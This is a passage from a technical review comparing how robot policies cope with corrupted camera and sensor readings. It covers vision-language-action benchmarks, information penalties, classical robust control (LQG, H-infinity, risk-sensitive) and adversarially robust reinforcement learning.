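The gain was much smaller on CALVIN, where StableVLA completed 2.13 tasks per chain under corruption and VLA-Adapter completed 1.96. This may be partly because the comparison was better controlled. For CALVIN, Fu and colleagues retrained VLA-Adapter under the same settings as StableVLA and used its best checkpoint. For LIBERO, they used the published VLA-Adapter models, while StableVLA had an additional round of training on images and text. StableVLA also handled some CALVIN corruptions worse than VLA-Adapter. At level 5, StableVLA completed 1.62 tasks with snow and 2.64 with frost, while VLA-Adapter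 completed 2.73 and 3.37.

Tests of individual components show that the gates matter, but they do not support the theory behind the gates. With the ordinary projector removed, so that everything passes through the filter, LIBERO success under corruption is 76.0%, which preserves most of the improvement over VLA-Adapter. On CALVIN, however, the filter alone completes only 1.64 tasks on average, even with clean images.

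Replacing the sigmoid with a softmax follows the standard bottleneck solution more closely, since a channel's cluster probabilities should add up to 1, but it lowers success on corrupted LIBERO images from 79.1% to 62.8%. On CALVIN, the softmax version completes 0.46 tasks whether the images are clean or corrupted. That policy is nearly useless, even though it counts as perfectly robust when robustness is measured by lost performance.

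### Oil on the lens

Fu and colleagues also tested the models on a physical two-armed robot with a camera on its head and one on each wrist. It had to pick and place objects, throw a small basketball, pour water, and pack a doll into a box. They added digital noise or blur to the images, smeared oil on the lens, or put a plastic cover over it. Each model had ten attempts per task in each setting.

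They report how far each model's success rate fell from its clean level, and StableVLA's fell least on average in every task. That measure favours models with low clean scores, because a model that succeeds 40% of the time cannot lose more than 40 points. Subtracting the losses from the clean scores gives the actual success rates, averaged here over the four tasks:

| Camera | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA | π0.5 |
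|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58% | 60% | 83% |
| Digital noise | 8% | 33% | 21% |
| Digital blur | 23% | 47% | 57% |
| Oil on the lens | 35% | 50% | 63% |
| Plastic cover | 20% | 48% | 53% |

StableVLA does better than VLA-Adapter in every row. With 40 attempts per model, the difference for the plastic cover is larger than chance would usually produce, but the difference for oil is not. Fu and colleagues' claim that their model surpasses π0.5 under physical corruption is true only of the drop in success rate, which is smaller for StableVLA. π0.5 still succeeds more often with both oil and the cover, and the success rate itself would matter more to someone choosing a robot for a dirty workshop.

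### A limit on tokens and a price on information

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) compares a hard limit on the representation with an information penalty. Its 49-million-parameter policy encodes each camera image as 256 tokens, one per patch. An optional layer compresses these into 48 tokens, whose contents partly depend on the instruction. The researchers trained the policy with and without this layer, and with and without a variational penalty, the upper bound on information that uses a fixed Gaussian prior. The paper reports success rates on clean LIBERO images.

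| Visual tokens per camera | No penalty, all suites | With penalty, all suites | No penalty, Goal | With penalty, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 83.2% | 77.8% | 55.8% | 33.6% |
| 48 | 97.0% | 75.9% | 95.8% | 33.0% |

The token limit raised average success by nearly 14 points, and the penalty lowered it in both cases. Most of the difference comes from Goal, where all tasks share a scene and only the instruction tells the robot what to do. Chen and colleagues swapped the instruction while keeping the image fixed. This changed the 48 tokens by 50%, but the 256 tokens by only 5%. With the penalty, the change in the 48 tokens fell to 14%. They attribute this to the penalty pulling every token towards the same prior, whatever the instruction, and so suppressing details that a particular task needs.

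This fits a weakness of the fixed prior described earlier, that part of the penalty depends on the shape of the representation and not on the information in it. But the experiment used only one penalty weight and one random seed. Other studies found that performance collapses when the weight is too high, so a lower weight might have done less harm.

Even a few tokens can hold a lot of information, so the token limit probably helps by letting the instruction select what reaches the policy.

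Chen and colleagues did not test robustness. They chose LIBERO because its test conditions match the training data, and they did not corrupt the images. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, success fell only from 75.8% to 73.4% when the scenes had random clutter, textures and lighting, but most of the training demonstrations had the same kinds of variation.

On a physical robot, the policy without the penalty placed a cup on a plate in all eight attempts in which someone moved the cup or plate midway, which shows that it responded to new observations. The camera worked normally, and the robot tests included no other policy for comparison.

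### Penalties tested with working cameras

Two other studies added an information penalty to the training of manipulation policies and reported better performance. In *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained policies to imitate demonstrations. Their training loss is the squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's, plus λ times a MINE estimate of the information that z keeps about the features extracted from the images, instruction and joint sensors together. One penalty therefore covers every input.

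The penalty improved the average success rate of all ten policies tested in simulation. Six policies with different vision encoders gained between 1.3 and 4.7 percentage points on CortexBench, a collection of single-task problems. Four gained between 4.2 and 8.9 points on LIBERO, including a transformer policy called BC-VILT, which rose from 48.2% to 53.8%. The gains were smallest on tasks whose images showed little except the robot and one object, as one would expect if the penalty removes irrelevant detail.

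The size of the gains is less certain. Bai and colleagues chose λ separately for different tasks, which gave the penalised policies extra chances to score well, and some scores varied by more than ten points between random seeds. The estimated information fell, in one suite to a quarter of its original value, but a MINE estimate can fall even when z keeps as much information as before. That probably happened here, because the part of the network that produces z adds no noise in their formulation. The penalty therefore changed the representation usefully, but perhaps without limiting information in the strict sense.

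Their theory, too, is about clean data. It bounds the gap between performance on the training demonstrations and on new data from the same source, and the bound tightens as z keeps less information. This could explain why the penalty helps a policy trained on only a few dozen demonstrations per task. The bound does not cover a corrupted camera, which produces data from a different source.

The experiment closest to a robustness test used a physical arm with a single camera. In the harder version, Bai and colleagues added distracting objects, moved the targets and introduced objects that the policy had not seen. With ten attempts per task, the penalised policy did better on most tasks. Because distracting objects change the scenery, this is some evidence in favour of the penalty, but the experiment made all three changes at once and did not corrupt the images. Bai and colleagues list robustness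 to changed environments among the questions they left underexplored.

Lin, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *DyGRO-VLA*, apply a similar penalty to a stronger model. They first train the model to imitate demonstrations while penalising the information z keeps about the observation. They then freeze the model and use reinforcement learning to train several small networks that correct its actions. They expect the penalty to remove background clutter and lighting from z, so that different tasks can share one representation.

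The full method succeeds on 97.1% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 96.8% without the penalty. If each suite had the usual 500 attempts, the difference is six successes in 2,000, which could easily be due to chance. The reinforcement learning stage contributed far more, raising the average from 92.7% to 97.1%. Scores on clean LIBERO are already near 100%, so a penalty has little room to help, and Lin and colleagues did not test the model with changed lighting or corrupted images on LIBERO.

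They also moved policies from simulation to a physical robot without further training. Over four tasks with 20 attempts each, their model succeeded in 57.5% of attempts and a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in 55%, a difference of two attempts in 80. They had randomly varied the simulated scenes during training, and they did not test a version without the penalty on the robot.

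### Training on perturbed inputs

The main alternative is to train the model on the kinds of disturbance it might encounter. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give the same action when a disturbance changes the input but not the task. It selects disturbances using a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and learns which disturbances do the most harm. It also trains the model against worst-case errors in the model's actions.

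The LIBERO tests cover 17 disturbances. Six affect the camera image: random noise, dead pixels, motion blur, colour changes, rotation and shifts. The others affect the robot's actions, the instruction or the surroundings. Averaged over all 17, the method raised the success rate by 12.6 percentage points for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and by 10.4 points for OpenVLA. On a physical arm with four types of disturbance, it beat π0 by 65.6 points when both had 25 demonstrations and by 30 points when both had 100.

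StableVLA's gain of about 21 points on LIBERO is not comparable with RobustVLA's 12.6. The starting models differ, most of the disturbances differ, and RobustVLA's average includes eleven disturbances that don't involve image corruption. Those eleven also show that a penalty on observations could address only a small part of the problem. Guo and colleagues found that errors in the actions were the most damaging kind. An error of 2.5% of the maximum cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and one of 5% made it fail completely.

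The experiments also included BYOVLA, which removes irrelevant visual information directly by using other models to find distracting regions of the image and paint over them. It raised success by only 4.0 points on average across the visual disturbances.

*Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and trains a separate network to clean its input images. It reports near-normal success even under severe corruption, so the corrupted images must still have contained nearly everything the policy needed. In those cases the policy failed because it could not process unfamiliar images, and making it keep less information would address that only indirectly.

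### Which results test the penalty

| Study | Information penalty in training | Policies with and without it compared | Corrupted images in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | No | – | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No | – | Yes |

Three of these studies test the information penalty, all with a working camera. Their results range from a clear gain to a large loss, and the effect is smallest in the strongest policy. The two studies that corrupt the images do not penalise information, so the evidence from large manipulation models does not yet show whether the penalty protects a robot from a bad camera.

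Lin and colleagues have already trained their model on LIBERO with and without the penalty, and the corruption library that Fu and colleagues used works on the same benchmark. The missing experiment, running both versions on corrupted images, would therefore need no further training.

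## Comparison with methods from control theory

Control engineers designed controllers for uncertain sensors and inaccurate models decades before anyone proposed the information penalty. Most of their methods provide guarantees but require known, linear dynamics. Each method covers particular kinds of error, and protecting a system against one kind can make another more harmful.

### LQG control and its missing margins

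LQG control combines a Kalman filter with the feedback gain that would be optimal if the filter's estimate were exact. The designer specifies the linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and the covariances of the disturbances and the sensor noise. If this description is correct and all the noise is Gaussian, the separation principle implies that no other controller achieves a lower expected cost.

A stability margin is the amount by which a feedback loop's gain (its strength) or timing can change before the system becomes unstable. A continuous-time linear-quadratic controller that measures the state exactly keeps the system stable even if the gain falls by nearly half or rises by any amount. In 1978, John Doyle used a system with two state variables to show that no such guarantee exists when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

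*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reworks Doyle's example for a controller that acts ten times a second. The system becomes unstable if the loop's gain rises by more than 0.07% or falls by more than 2%, or if its phase shifts by more than 0.07 degrees. In a loop with one sensor and one actuator, a scale error in the sensor has the same effect on stability as one in the actuator. A sensor that reads 0.1% too high would therefore destabilise this system.

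In the original continuous-time example, the gain can rise by at most the fraction 1/(df), where

d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

Here σ is the strength of the disturbances relative to the sensor noise, and q is the weight on state errors relative to control effort. When both are 1,000, the fraction is 0.09%. Assuming a noisier sensor lowers σ and widens the margin, but even with σ and q near zero the fraction is only 6%. As in the unstable scalar example, there is little room for a more cautious design.

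An LQG designer has to check the robustness of each design separately. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) derives how much modelling error a particular LQG controller can tolerate, but the amount depends on the system. One remedy, loop transfer recovery, designs the filter for fictitious extra noise at the actuators. The estimate then follows the sensor readings more closely, but a designer would want the opposite if the sensor were noisy.

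### H-infinity control

H-infinity control replaces the noise distribution with a worst case. The designer specifies the dynamics, the cost and the places where disturbances can enter. For a system that starts at rest, the controller then guarantees that

total cost ≤ γ² × (sum of the squared disturbances)

for every disturbance sequence of finite energy, whether it is random, constant or chosen by an adversary. The number γ is the worst amplification, and the designer looks for a controller that makes it small. The guarantee covers sensor errors if the designer includes them among the disturbances.

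Making a controller robust often drastically worsens its performance under ordinary random disturbances, according to Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*.

A worst-case design doesn't necessarily react less to its sensor. The table is for the same stable scalar system as before, with a = 0.9 and unmodelled sensor noise of variance 4. The worst-case amplification is calculated by giving a sensor error of 2 the same weight as a disturbance of 1 to the state.

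| Controller | Gain | Variance with random sensor noise | State error from a constant sensor error of 1 | Worst amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information limit | 0.90 | 4.24 | 0.90 | 2.06 |
| Limit of 0.4 bits | 0.38 | 2.67 | 0.79 | 2.61 |
| Best for this random noise | 0.31 | 2.12 | 0.76 | 2.86 |

Among controllers that react only to the latest reading, the one with no information limit has the smallest worst-case amplification of disturbances, because the most damaging disturbance here is a steady one, and a controller with low gain lets its effect build up. The information limit greatly reduces the effect of random sensor noise, but it reduces the effect of a constant sensor error by only 12%, so it would help little against a miscalibrated sensor.

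### Risk-sensitive control

Risk-sensitive control keeps the noise distribution but replaces the average of the total cost C with

(1/θ)·log E[exp(θC)],

which is the entropic risk, rescaled by a number θ that sets how heavily bad outcomes count. Its connection with robustness comes from an identity that *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy-Entropy Duality* (2026) states for any function f and nominal distribution P:

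log E_P[exp(f)] = the maximum over all Q of { E_Q[f] − D(Q‖P) }.

For any single Q, this identity gives the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which Pacelli and Majumdar's 2018 theorem depends on. Replacing f with θC and dividing by θ shows that the exponential cost equals the maximum over Q of E_Q[C] − D(Q‖P)/θ. A controller that minimises this cost is playing against an opponent who may change the distribution of the disturbances but is penalised by 1/θ for each nat of D(Q‖P). *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem* (2025) uses the identity this way to turn a risk-sensitive problem into a game over average cost.

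The designer can also set a limit d on the divergence. The worst average cost over all distributions within d nats of P is then

the minimum over θ of { (1/θ)·log E_P[exp(θC)] + d/θ }.

For a given d, the designer finds the matching θ and solves a risk-sensitive problem. *Distributionally Robust LQG control under Distributed Uncertainty* (2023) applies the same duality to LQG control. As θ approaches zero, the controller approaches ordinary LQG. As θ rises, nominal performance worsens and the controller approaches an H-infinity design, until the exponential cost becomes infinite for every controller at some critical value of θ.

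Shifting a Gaussian reading by one standard deviation changes its distribution by half a nat, so a limit of d = 5 nats covers such a bias over ten readings. Sensor noise with 13 times the assumed variance, roughly what the hopping robot faced, uses 4.7 nats per sensor variable at every reading. If the nominal model has a perfect sensor, any noise is infinitely far from that model, so no finite d covers it.

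The bound behind the information penalty uses the same inequality less effectively than risk-sensitive control does. In risk-sensitive control, the designer fixes d before designing the policy, whereas the allowance in Pacelli and Majumdar's bound depends on the finished policy.

Risk-sensitive control measures the divergence on the disturbances and sensor noise, which the controller cannot influence. By the data-processing inequality, the behaviour of the whole system diverges by at most this amount. Pacelli and Majumdar instead measure the divergence on the resulting behaviour, which makes their condition hard to check.

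Finally, a risk-sensitive controller minimises the exponential cost, whereas the information penalty approximates it with the ordinary average. In 2018, Pacelli and Majumdar planned to minimise their bound directly, which they expected might improve robustness. But in 2020, they kept the approximation because the gradient of the exponential cost was hard to compute.

### Adversarially robust linear-quadratic control

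Lee and colleagues combine random and worst-case disturbances. In their model,

x' = Ax + Bu + w + δ,

where w is random and an adversary chooses δ after seeing everything up to that moment, including w. The designer sets the adversary's average power, and the controller minimises the expected cost against the most damaging δ. Without the adversary this is the LQG problem, and without the random noise it is the H-infinity problem.

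When the controller measures the state exactly, the solution has a simple form, which Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, derived first. Let γ² be the price the adversary pays per unit of squared disturbance, and let P measure how steeply the future cost rises with the state. In one dimension, the best attack is

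δ = P/(γ² − P) × (where the state would otherwise go).

The adversary pushes the state further in the direction it is already moving. The controller acts as if future errors were penalised more heavily, so it reacts more strongly to its measurements.

The robust controller's higher gain can make a noisy sensor more harmful. For example, with a = 0.9, equal weights on the squared state and action, random disturbances of variance 1, and γ² = 5, the adversary pushes the state 45% further than it would otherwise go. The robust controller has a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary one, and its nominal cost is 1.4% higher. With unmodelled sensor noise of variance 1, the robust controller's cost is 2.48 and the ordinary controller's is 2.20. A designer who expects corrupted readings needs the 2023 version, in which the adversary can also alter the measurements. Lee and colleagues know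 of no algorithm that provably finds that controller, but their alternating procedure works well in practice.

They also bound the nominal performance that robustness costs. For exact state measurements and a large enough γ, the loss is at most of the order of

σ²/(γ⁴·ν)

and at least of the order of σ²·η²/γ⁴, where σ² is the variance of the random disturbances. Doubling γ, which makes the adversary weaker, therefore reduces both bounds about sixteenfold. The number η measures how far disturbances can move the state under the ordinary controller.

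The quantity ν measures controllability, meaning how strongly actions can move the state in the direction they influence least. The proof treats the adversary as a small change to the matrices A and B. If actions have little influence over some direction, such a change can greatly alter the future cost, and therefore which controller is best.

In one of their test systems, the position changes by ρ times the velocity at each step, and the action changes the velocity. Over two steps, ν is 0.38 when ρ is 1 and 0.011 when ρ is 0.15. In simulations, the trade-off between nominal performance and robustness was more severe when ρ was small.

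A similar result holds for estimating the state, with observability (how clearly the readings reveal each part of the state) in place of controllability. When observability and controllability are both poor, the effects compound. In a simulated pole-balancing task, fixing the camera on a lower point of the pole reduced observability and worsened the trade-off. These bounds are better for comparing systems than for predicting losses, since in one estimation test the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high.

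### An adversary who must leave some information

Mutual information can also define the limits of an attack. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of LQG Control under Adversarial Attack* (Li, Dán and Liu, 2020) studies an adversary who rescales a one-dimensional state and adds Gaussian noise before the controller sees it. To keep the attack hard to detect, the adversary must leave at least R bits of information about the state in each observation.

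If the scale is fixed, there is a single equilibrium in which neither side randomises its strategy. The adversary adds as much noise as the limit allows, and the controller multiplies its ordinary gain by

1 − 2^(−2R).

An R-bit information limit lowers the gain in the scalar example by this factor. So the limit sets the right gain for this attack, but it also adds noise of its own, which the best response does not. Over an unlimited time, the cost per step stays finite only if R is greater than log₂|a|, the minimum given by the data-rate theorem.

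The result depends on the adversary revealing the scale and the amount of noise after each step, which Li, Dán and Liu call a strong assumption. If the adversary can choose these at random, the only equilibria are "babbling" ones, in which the observations are useless to the controller.

### Cameras as sensors

These methods assume a sensor with a simple mathematical description, which a camera lacks. A common solution is to train a network that turns each image into an estimate of, say, a vehicle's position, and treat that network as a noisy sensor. This leaves open what happens when the network's errors differ from those in training.

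*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that accuracy and robustness conflict for linear filters with a constant gain. It measures accuracy by the average squared error under the assumed noise, and robustness by how slowly that error grows as the sensor noise increases. In a stable system, the Kalman filter is the most accurate, and accepting a larger error under the assumed noise always allows a more robust filter, until the gain reaches zero and the filter ignores the sensor.

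Rearranging their formula for the best compromise shows that the filter is an ordinary Kalman filter designed for extra noise of equal variance on every reading. If the unknown noise adds a total variance of at most g, and g is small, the filter with the best worst-case performance is designed for an extra variance of g on each reading. The optimal way to trade accuracy for robustness to sensor noise in such a filter is therefore to design it for a noisier sensor, which is the precaution missing from the hopping-robot test.

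In the scalar example, a controller designed for a sensor noise variance of 1 does better than the 0.4-bit information limit. It gives a variance of 1.15 with a clean sensor and 2.48 when the noise variance is actually 4, compared with 1.87 and 2.67 under the limit.

Al Makdah and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle that follows a set path, raising the variance of its position readings from 0.1 to 2.5. The cautious filter, which in effect assumed a variance of about 3.4, followed the path better than the Kalman filter under the heavier noise and worse under the original noise. This trade-off also appeared with non-Gaussian errors taken from a driving simulator in clear and rainy weather. In another calculation, lowering the controller's gain gave the same trade-off as making the filter more cautious. The proof concerns changes in the noise covariance, so it does not cover a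 single worst-case image or a constant bias.

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, instead bound the network's error. If the error near each training example changes by at most S per unit of distance in the state, then at a distance s from an example it is at most the error on that example plus S·s. The controller treats this bound as the worst-case sensor error and keeps the system close to states it visited in training.

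The bound on the perception error depends on how far the vehicle strays, which in turn depends on the perception error. Suppose the training error is 0.1 metres, S is 0.2, and the vehicle strays by at most 0.5 metres plus twice the perception error. The perception error e then satisfies e ≤ 0.1 + 0.2·(0.5 + 2e), so it is at most 0.33 metres, and the vehicle strays by at most 1.17 metres. The argument works because 0.2 × 2 is less than 1, but it also requires the vehicle to remain within the region where the bound on S holds.

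To estimate S, the designer needs densely spaced images with known states. At ten steps per dimension, a four-dimensional state space requires 10,000 images around each training example. The main analysis also assumes that the state alone determines the image. Dean and colleagues explain that the analysis extends to image noise if the network's response to that noise is bounded, but a new wall or a sticker on a road sign can break the assumption.

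### When the sensor model is wrong

For nonlinear problems, *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) bounds how much a designer loses by optimising for the wrong model. The bounds cover simultaneous errors in the dynamics, the sensor model and the initial beliefs, including the realistic case in which the controller also uses the wrong model to interpret its readings.

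The bounds measure the error in the sensor model by total variation, which is based on the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. Demirci and colleagues prove that a more forgiving measure, based on how far apart the readings are, is not enough. For example, one sensor might read 0 when an object is on the left and 0.001 when it is on the right, while another always reads 0. Their readings never differ by more than 0.001, but only the first sensor's readings can be used to tell which side the object is on.

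Total variation distance can be large even when a camera image changes very little. Suppose a 64 × 64 colour image has independent Gaussian noise in each of its 12,288 values, and the scene becomes brighter by a twentieth of that noise's standard deviation. The total variation distance is then above 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, because the tiny changes add up across the image. A network might handle the brighter images well, but the bound would be nearly useless. The bound is better suited to sensors with only a few readings.

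### Where the penalty has an advantage

No published experiment appears to compare the information penalty with H-infinity, risk-sensitive or adversarially robust control. Pacelli and Majumdar's baselines included no robust controller. Any ranking of the methods therefore rests on theory and small calculations.

The penalty's main advantage is that its learned version works with images and nonlinear dynamics without requiring the designer to model the dynamics or the sensor noise. Dean and colleagues' approach also works with images, but it requires known linear dynamics.

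The penalty has no advantage when the designer can say which errors to expect. H-infinity control, risk-sensitive control and the adversarial method all start from a stated set of disturbances, so the designer knows what the guarantee covers. The value of λ does not correspond to any particular amount of noise, bias or tampering.

| Method | What the designer specifies | What it guarantees | Cost in nominal performance |
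|---|---|---|---|
| Information penalty | Cost function and λ | No general guarantee for a stated set of sensor errors | Usually grows with λ |
| LQG | Linear dynamics and noise covariances | Lowest average cost if the model is right, but no stability margin | None |
| H-infinity | Linear dynamics and where disturbances enter | A limit on the amplification of any disturbance of finite energy | Often large |
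| Risk-sensitive | Dynamics, nominal noise distribution and d | A limit on average cost for every distribution within d nats | Grows with d |
| Adversarially robust | Linear dynamics, noise covariance and the adversary's power | Lowest expected cost against that adversary, when the state is measured exactly | Larger when controllability is poor |
| Kalman filter with extra assumed noise | Linear dynamics, noise covariances and a limit on the added noise | Best worst-case accuracy for small increases in noise | Grows with the assumed noise |
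| Perception with bounded error | Linear dynamics, images with known states and a bound on S | Bounded errors near the training data | Depends on the size of the error bound |

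## Comparison with training and certification against worst-case observations

Robust reinforcement learning, like H-infinity control, starts from a specified set of possible errors. Its usual setting is the state-adversarial decision process. At each step, an adversary who knows the true state x gives the policy a reading y that may differ from x by at most ε in each coordinate. (From here on, ε is the attack radius, not an error rate.) The policy chooses its action from y, but the reward and the next state depend on x and the action, so the adversary can do harm only by misleading the policy.

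The earlier Ant tests did not include an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which can do far more damage than a gradient attack. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, a gradient attack lowered the return of an ordinary HalfCheetah policy from 5,917 to 3,447, and a trained attacker lowered it to −128. The gradient attack did more damage to some other policies, so a thorough test needs both attacks.

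### Penalising sensitivity to the reading

A smoothness penalty discourages the policy from changing its behaviour when the reading changes slightly. For each state, it finds the reading within ε that changes the policy's action probabilities most, measures that change as a divergence, and averages the result over states. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the return lost to the worst attack is at most

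2R/(1 − γ)² × (average over states of the largest total variation distance within the radius),

where R is the largest reward per step and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and rewards are never negative, a policy cannot lose more than 100R in any case. The bound is then informative only if the distance averages less than 0.5%.

An information penalty compares the actions taken in each state with the actions taken overall, since the mutual information I(x;u) is the average divergence between the two. A smoothness penalty compares each state only with its neighbours, so the two penalties can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose the motors of the earlier robot, which pushes itself towards a mark, add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each push. A full push whose direction depends only on which side of the mark the robot is on conveys 1 bit about its position, and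 a gentle push of −0.1x conveys 2.4 bits, so the information penalty is larger for the gentle push. With a radius of 1 cm, the average smoothness penalty is 200 nats for the full push, because a false reading near the mark can reverse it, and 0.005 nats for the gentle push.

A change of scenery, such as a new wall, alters many pixels by far more than any ε in common use, so a smoothness penalty does not directly limit the policy's response to it. An information penalty on I(y;z) can limit that response if the walls vary in training.

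Andam and colleagues show that their bounds also cover two other training methods. One of them, Radial, computes the ordinary training loss with the most pessimistic action probabilities that any reading within ε could produce. The new bound for Radial contains the smoothness penalty as a second term, which helps explain why Radial and the penalty work better together. Andam and colleagues also adjust the penalty's weight during training. The designer sets the fraction of the return that an attack may remove, and the program raises the weight when the estimated reduction exceeds that fraction. Eysenbach and colleagues similarly adjust λ to meet a limit set in bits.

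Each cell gives the nominal return, then the lowest average return under three types of trained attack. Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 attackers with different settings against each method on each task.

| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty, fixed weight | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Smoothness penalty, adjusted weight | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
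| Radial alone | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial and smoothness, fixed weight | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| Radial and smoothness, adjusted weight | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

Adding the smoothness penalty to Radial raised the return under attack on every task. Adjusting the weight helped greatly on Walker2d but less consistently on the other tasks. The researchers picked each policy from a larger set by its return under attack, so these returns are somewhat inflated. The stated tolerance did not hold on Hopper, where the policy in the last row was allowed to lose 20% and lost 43%. In practice, the program drops some terms of the bound and estimates others from recent runs.

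### Training against an adversary

Smoothness cannot help a robot that has already chosen a risky route. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives the example of two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The wide bridge is the better choice in fog, but a policy learns this only if its training accounts for the later effects of bad readings.

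One way to achieve this is to train the policy and an attacker in turn, each against the latest version of the other. This roughly doubles the amount of experience needed. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* replaces the trained attacker with a virtual one. Because the attacker's gain is the policy's loss, the policy's own estimate V(x,y) of the return from acting on y in state x also shows how useful that false reading is to the attacker. The virtual attacker picks y within the radius with a probability proportional to

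exp(−V(x,y)/α),

where α is the price it pays for each nat by which its choices depart from uniform random error. A large α gives random noise and a small α gives nearly the worst case. This is the exponential form of the Gibbs controller, with the charge now on the adversary.

The next table again shows each nominal return followed by the worst return under attack. PPO and SAC are standard learning algorithms, and SAC also rewards randomness in the actions.

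| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,917 → −128 | 3,018 → 871 | 3,895 → 540 | 5,628 → −404 |
| PPO, trained attacker | 5,082 → 3,504 | 3,484 → 1,806 | 3,948 → 2,359 | 5,433 → 2,408 |
| SAC | 10,985 → −51 | 3,199 → 2,979 | 5,866 → 337 | 6,583 → −1,953 |
| SAC, smoothness penalty | 6,350 → 2,026 | 3,237 → 2,947 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 6,790 → 68 |
| SAC, virtual attacker | 5,881 → 3,584 | 3,228 → 2,986 | 5,604 → 4,981 | 6,719 → 2,757 |

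The virtual attacker makes the biggest difference on HalfCheetah and Ant. It also requires less training experience, with 1 million steps on HalfCheetah compared with 10 million for a real attacker. Small differences between the two tables mean little, because each method's figures come from 20 episodes with one policy, the median of several training runs, and the attackers differ from those of Andam and colleagues.

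The loss in nominal return varies widely between tasks. On HalfCheetah, training with the virtual attacker cuts SAC's nominal return by nearly half. The robust policy then has the higher average return only if more than 58% of runs face the worst attack, by the break-even formula used earlier for the ball catcher. On Ant there was no nominal loss, so the robust policy is better at any rate of attack. RobustVLA, described earlier, applies the same general idea to manipulation models.

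### Acting on the worst state consistent with the history

A robot can also defend itself when it acts. If it knows ε, it knows that the true state lies within ε of each reading. It can use the dynamics to predict how this set of possible states changes, discard any state that the next reading rules out, and choose the action whose worst value over the remaining set is highest. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which introduced this rule, also uses worst-case reasoning when it learns the value of each action.

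Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, asked which of the two uses provides the robustness. They learned one set of values with the worst-case update and another with the ordinary update, collecting data under attack in both cases, and then ran each set with both rules for acting. The first test was a 5 × 5 grid with a prize and a bomb. Each step costs 1 point, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the attacker can shift the robot's apparent position by one cell. The last column gives the average, over 500 training runs, of the worst result among 21 trained attackers and no attacker.

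| Values learned with | Rule for acting | Return, no attacker | Return, worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case update | Worst-case | −687 | −744 |
| Worst-case update | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Ordinary update | Worst-case | −732 | −848 |
| Ordinary update | Ordinary | 7 | −950 |

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the rule for acting. The rule improved the worst result in 90% of runs with the first set of values and 76% with the second. The averages support this conclusion less clearly, since starting from the bottom row, the rule saves 102 points and the worst-case update then saves another 104. However, the worst-case update does not help without the rule.

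The conclusion is much firmer on a continuous version of the grid, where an ordinary agent scored −20.8 under a search attack and the full method scored 2.0. In a smaller comparison over five runs, the worst-case rule scored 1.9 with ordinary values and 0.8 with worst-case values.

The rule can greatly reduce performance when nobody is attacking. On the small grid, the set of possible positions still contained three or four cells on average, some of them next to the bomb, and about 70% of episodes ended with the robot still wandering at the step limit. In more than half of the training runs, the full method got its lowest return with no attacker. On the continuous grid, where the radius was small compared with the map, the full method scored 3.7 without an attacker, compared with 4.1 for the ordinary agent.

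The continuous grid results are also evidence against limiting the information a policy keeps, because keeping more information about the state improved robustness there. A version that forgot the history and used only the current reading scored −26.0 under the search attack, worse than the ordinary agent. An attacker can falsify each reading within the radius, but the readings must still be consistent over time, and a robot with a memory can use that consistency. The method needs an accurate model of the dynamics, and in this experiment the agent had the true one.

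### Certified lower bounds

Unlike a test against particular attackers, a certificate gives a computed return that no attack within the limit can push the policy below. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, obtain one by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy uses it. If the adversary shifts a reading by ε, the noisy readings before and after the shift have a total variation distance of

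2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

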